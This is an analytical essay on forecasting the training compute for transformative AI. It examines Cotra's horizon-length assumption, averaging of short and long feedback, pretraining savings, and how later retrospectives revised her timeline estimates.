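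In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work without such a clear goal. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers connected with NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

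Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question unusually harshly. But the failures are what we would expect if training had made agents good at carrying out steps but not nearly as good at deciding which steps were worth taking. Careful work also could not make up for an unsound plan in the earlier fifty-step project.

A similar gap appears in puzzles, where it is easier to see what went wrong. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested ten agents, and all did worse as the puzzles required more moves. On a nut-and-bolt sorting puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed 65 changes from a given position, while a human player needed 431 and started again 17 times. The human did better on another puzzle, where the player has to judge a move by the options it leaves open. The comparison uses a single human attempt in each setting, so it is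 weak evidence about people in general.

Keeping options open matters in research as well. A researcher may collect extra samples in January so that she can still change her hypothesis in June. Training a model only on one-day tasks would do little to teach it this habit, because collecting extra samples takes time and each task would end before they became useful. Developers could reward the model for collecting them, but someone would first have to know that they were worth collecting.

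## What the argument changes in training-compute estimates

Practice on short tasks gave the models in these experiments some of the ability they needed for longer ones, and some practice on longer tasks improved them further. The compute for a transformative model therefore depends on how much of its training has to be on long tasks. To convert a horizon into FLOP, we can divide the median for Cotra's medium range, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, by its median horizon of 8.8 hours. This gives about 10³⁰ FLOP for each subjective second of effective horizon length. The same calculation gives about a third as much for her short range and about three times as much for her long range.

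### How developers might shorten the horizon

Cotra expected long horizons by default but listed several ways to avoid them. One is to have people reward a model now for behaviour they expect to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. If recognising good work takes a much smaller network than producing it, developers need people's judgements only to train a small grader, which they can then use to score a large model's work as often as they like.

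Developers could also train a model on single steps of reasoning. Someone who sells her company can usually explain the decision in such steps: the offer was good because the company was worth less than it seemed, and it was worth less because it had too few users. A model could learn to make short inferences like these, combine thousands of them into a decision, and then learn to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its program for board games, in essentially this way.

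Some skills may carry over to longer problems without extra training. In Cotra's example, a large enough model that practises arithmetic on numbers of many sizes would probably learn the general rules and apply them to much longer numbers. But the small networks failed on longer grid-map paths, so we can't assume that skills will carry over, even when every part of a long problem resembles a short one.

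Other jobs already come in short pieces. A venture capitalist spends a limited time studying each company before deciding whether to invest. She may wait years to learn whether she was right, but a model in her position would not have to run during those years, so the effective horizon length could be days. A developer who relied on this would save compute but would still have to wait for the companies to succeed or fail.

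Cotra thought developers would need a lot of know-how to use these methods fully. She thought it more plausible that they could reduce the horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### Averaging short and long horizons

A model may also need very few long examples if the long-horizon part of the task is simple. Cotra imagines a simulated creature that has to control a complicated body. It earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is difficult but gives feedback at every step, whereas learning to keep going left is easy but takes 10,000 steps to test. With N examples of the first kind and M of the second, the average horizon is:

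(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

If N is a million and M is a hundred, the average is only two steps. She warns that it is hard to tell how much of a network any one skill uses, or whether the question makes sense.

Cotra was undecided between two views of how large M has to be. If a model can learn nearly everything from next-word prediction, M is negligible and the average horizon is close to one second. If 1% of the data points have to be a year long, the average horizon is about 1% of a year, or 3 × 10⁵ seconds, even if the rest are very short. Training would then take about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

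Cotra also describes a compromise in which practice at each length partly prepares the model for the next. A share q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, a share q of what remains to the next, and so on. With ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), her results are 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. These figures require the last timescale to receive all the remaining data, and the other two rows below follow the same rule.

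| q | Share of data points lasting 32 years | Average horizon | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | about 10³⁸ FLOP |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | about 9 × 10³² FLOP |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

When q is 0.8, only one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but those data points account for more than half of the average. To get the horizon right, a forecaster would have to know the share of very long data points to within about one in a million, and nobody can measure that for a model that doesn't exist yet.

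### The average horizon of a human life

The counting argument seems to offer a way to estimate this share from people. Suppose every second of a person's first 32 years is one data point, which makes a billion, and that she also gets forty complete outcomes from year-long projects. Her average horizon is:

(10⁹ × 1 + 40 × 3.15 × 10⁷) / (10⁹ + 40) ≈ 2.3 seconds

If training takes 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon, training a model with this mixture would take about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is roughly 140,000 times less than it would take if 1% of the data points had to be a year long.

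But this calculation would give about the same answer for almost any life. Projects done one after another can't take longer in total than the life itself, so including them can at most double the total time. Her average would therefore be at most about two seconds whether she ran forty one-year projects or one forty-year project. (It is 2.3 here because the calculation counts forty years of projects but only 32 years of seconds.) If she got feedback once a minute instead, the average would be a little over two minutes.

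The average would also be 2.3 seconds for someone who learned everything she knew from the forty outcomes and nothing from the billion seconds, because it depends only on how her time is divided, not on which parts she learned from. Using it as an estimate of H therefore assumes that she learned mostly from the seconds, which is what the counting argument is supposed to show.

A machine with the same mixture would need far more than forty projects. A model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, and needs 10³⁰ FLOP of training for each second of horizon, has to learn from 10¹⁴ data points. If forty in every billion lasted a year, four million would be year-long projects. Running them would roughly double the training compute, and the developer would also need to find four million suitable projects and a way to judge their results.

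A model that learned less from each project than a person does would need a larger share of its data points to be a year long. If it needed ten thousand times the human share, 0.04% of its data points would be that long. The average horizon would rise to about 3.5 hours and the compute to about 10³⁴ FLOP, in Cotra's medium range. We can't determine from the number of outcomes in a career whether this multiplier is one or ten thousand.

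### What pretraining could save

One way to avoid long examples is to pretrain a model on plentiful short ones and then fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller number of examples of the target task. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated how much this could save in a comment on Cotra's draft. He started from a law that researchers had fitted to models pretrained on text and then fine-tuned on computer code:

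D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the number of target-task examples the developer uses, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the number of further examples that pretraining replaces.

Shah supposed that a transformative task needs 10¹³ examples, each lasting ten million times as long as a pretraining example. If a pretraining example lasts one second, each example of the transformative task lasts nearly four months. Without pretraining, learning this task would take ten million times as much compute as learning a short task that needed the same number of examples.

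He then asked what would happen if developers made the model c times larger. The larger model needs c^0.8 times as much pretraining data and c times as much compute for each data point, so pretraining costs c^1.8 times as much. In return, the number of long examples falls to about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ / c^2.1. (This approximation holds only when c is large enough for pretraining to replace most of the long examples.) As a multiple of the cost of the short task, his total is:

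c^1.8 + 7.7 × 10¹¹ / c^2.1

Total compute is lowest when the model is 1,163 times larger, at about 6 × 10⁵ times the compute for the short task. If the short task takes 10²⁹ FLOP, pretraining reduces the total about seventeenfold, from 10³⁶ to 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. But the model still needs about 3 × 10¹¹ long examples, roughly seven billion times as many as the forty in a career.

Even this saving seems to depend on an omission, because Shah included the larger model's extra compute for pretraining but apparently not for fine-tuning. A model 1,163 times larger uses about 1,163 times as much compute on each long example. Pretraining cuts the number of long examples by a factor of 35, so training on them would take about 33 times as much compute as it did without pretraining. Once this is included, enlarging the model never reduces total compute under his assumptions. Pretraining a model of the original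 size still reduces it, but only by about 13%.

Shah called the calculation bogus and said that different constants could change the answer wildly. He saw no reason why a law fitted to text and code should apply to a transformative task, or to models that large. In *How do scaling laws work for fine tuning*, a discussion from April 2021, he confirmed that the calculation was his and that it included the compute used for pretraining.

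Later work supports his doubt about the constants. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) fitted a law with a "transfer gap", which indicates how well pretraining on one kind of data prepares a model for another. The gap varied significantly between datasets. Pretraining is a cost-effective way to improve a model when the gap is small, but collecting good examples of the target task is more cost-effective when it is large. If the gap between ordinary text and year-long projects is small, Shah's figures could be far too pessimistic.

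The 2021 discussion was about a more hopeful result, in which researchers had adapted pretrained models to very different tasks by changing only 0.1% of their parameters. If the number of long examples needed depends only on how many parameters change, then with Cotra's exponent of 0.8, a developer would need about 250 times fewer. In *How do scaling laws work for fine tuning*, Shah guessed that something like this was right, but he thought the adapted models were weak, probably no better than much smaller models trained from scratch. Another participant pointed out that the developer still has to run the whole model on every example.

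### The gap that remains at a one-second horizon

Even if the counting argument is completely right, and a model can learn everything it needs from feedback that arrives every second, the formula gives 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP. At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or 32 years, so the model would need 100,000 to a million times as much.

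A shorter horizon can't close this gap, because one second is already the lowest value in Cotra's range. A factor of ten comes from her assumption that the model performs ten times as many operations per subjective second as a brain. The rest comes from sample efficiency, since the model needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, or 300,000 to three million years, while the person has had 32 years.

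Existing models need far more experience than people even on tasks with quick feedback. GPT-3 got feedback at every word, yet by Cotra's estimate it went through about 100 human lifetimes of reading. OpenAI's Dota program played for about 200 lifetimes. People's ability to learn long projects from few outcomes is therefore partly an instance of their general ability to learn from little experience.

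Cotra considered the possibility that training a transformative model would take about as much compute as a person's brain uses while growing up. She multiplied that amount by 1,000, partly because people's inventions tend to take more resources to make than nature's equivalents, and partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about objects, faces and language. This gave a median of about 10²⁷ FLOP. She raised it to 10²⁸ because companies could already afford the lower amounts and had not produced such a model.

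She gave this hypothesis a probability of only 5%. It could be true if a model much smaller than a brain were enough and the horizon were between one and ten seconds. Otherwise, researchers would have to find a learning method that needed far less data than current ones. A forecaster who accepts the counting argument therefore has reason to move from the long range to the short one, but still needs a separate argument about sample efficiency to go as low as 10²⁸.

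### Whether anyone can measure the horizon

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review from the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the assumption that a task's horizon, or how long feedback takes to arrive, helps predict the compute needed to learn it. When you balance a pole on your hand, you get feedback in under a second. When you run a company, you may wait months or years. If training compute grew in proportion to the horizon, learning to run a company could take up to a hundred million times as much compute as learning to balance a pole.

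The review tentatively concludes that applying the hypothesis naively overestimates the compute needed to train for long tasks, because developers can do most of the training on short tasks or work up from easy versions to hard ones. It suggests splitting training into phases and estimating the compute for each separately. For example, pretraining a language model has a horizon of one token, while later training on people's ratings of its answers arguably has a longer one. The reviewer had not tested this approach.

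This criticism applies most directly to anyone who gives a year-long project a one-year horizon just because it takes a year. Cotra avoids that mistake by spreading her probability over nine orders of magnitude, but the reviewer doubts that anyone can narrow the range much. Measuring a horizon by experiment takes careful work, and even leading laboratories have probably got related measurements wrong. The alternative is to reason about how people do the job. In a reply to a reader of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, the reviewer says that people learning to run a company probably get much of the relevant feedback in far less than months or years, but that nobody knows how to divide the job into short tasks or how much each one matters.

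This is close to premise 4 of the counting argument, and the reviewer takes it as a reason to lean towards shorter horizons. A stronger reason in the same reply is that researchers have repeatedly turned long tasks into short learning problems for machines, as with language-model pretraining. The reviewer gives no new estimate of how far below a year the horizon for running a company might be.

### How the forecast has changed since 2020

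In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". Her median date for the arrival of transformative AI was then about 2050. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and her median had moved to 2040.

Shorter horizons contributed to this change. She lowered H mainly by switching to an easier job, automating AI research, which would take a smaller model and probably a shorter horizon than automating science in general. She had not changed her mind about how people learn, and in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* she reported little evidence that training models to learn slow, complex skills needed much less compute than she had expected.

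By contrast, a 2022 result raises her compute estimates. Her formula makes data grow with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, but researchers at DeepMind found that it should grow in direct proportion. For a model a thousand times larger than the ones used to fit the formula, this means about four times as much data, which is a small correction compared with the factor of ten million between her short and long medians.

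*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to her underestimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. The compute available for training also grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Effective compute, which counts both more computation and better use of it, therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra's assumptions had implied 3.6. When a later analyst put the measured growth into a 2023 successor to her model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

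The retrospective adds that the choice of horizon barely matters, because the estimate hardly changes if you keep only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days. But that anchor is in the middle of Cotra's range, so removing the extremes on both sides barely changes the average. Someone persuaded by the counting argument would remove only the high side. Cotra gave 20% to the short range, 30% to the medium and 15% to the long. Moving the 45% on medium and long horizons to the short range would lower her overall median from around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to somewhere above 10³¹, perhaps by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

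*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also argues that METR's results rule out an effective horizon of seconds, because models can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR's results measure time horizon, not effective horizon length. If training mostly on next-word prediction produced a model that could do hours of work, that would be evidence for a short effective horizon.

Its argument against a horizon of years is better. It suggests that employees at AI companies may stay for less than a year on average. If so, successive employees can do valuable long projects even though none of them works on one from start to finish. This applies a version of the counting argument to organisations. The argument's weakness is that many of those employees will have finished long projects elsewhere, such as a doctorate.

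### How far current training runs are from the estimates

Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year since then, it reached about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. This is an extrapolation, not a published figure for any model. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year from 2020, a run of that size would match one of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 methods.

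That is about what Cotra's formula gives for a one-second horizon. If the horizon were that short and her other medians were right, developers should be able to train a transformative model about now. The table shows how much more compute they would need for each of her horizon ranges.

| Range | Median compute, 2020 methods | Multiple of a 2026 run | Years at 10.7 times a year | Years at 3.6 times a year |
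|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10³¹ FLOP | about 30 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | about 100,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Long | 10³⁸ FLOP | about 300 million | 8 | 15 |

Moving from the long horizon range to the short one brings the date forward by about seven years at the recent rate of growth in effective compute, and by nearly thirteen at the rate Cotra expected. The horizon matters less when effective compute grows faster, and that part of the retrospective's claim is sound.

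Growth may not stay this fast. Eight more years at 3.6 times a year would make the largest training run about 28,000 times its current size, and developers may be unable to pay for that. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, the price of compute halves every two and a half years and algorithms double in efficiency every two to three. If spending stopped rising but these two trends continued, effective compute would grow by about 75% a year, and getting from the short median to the long one would take 29 years.
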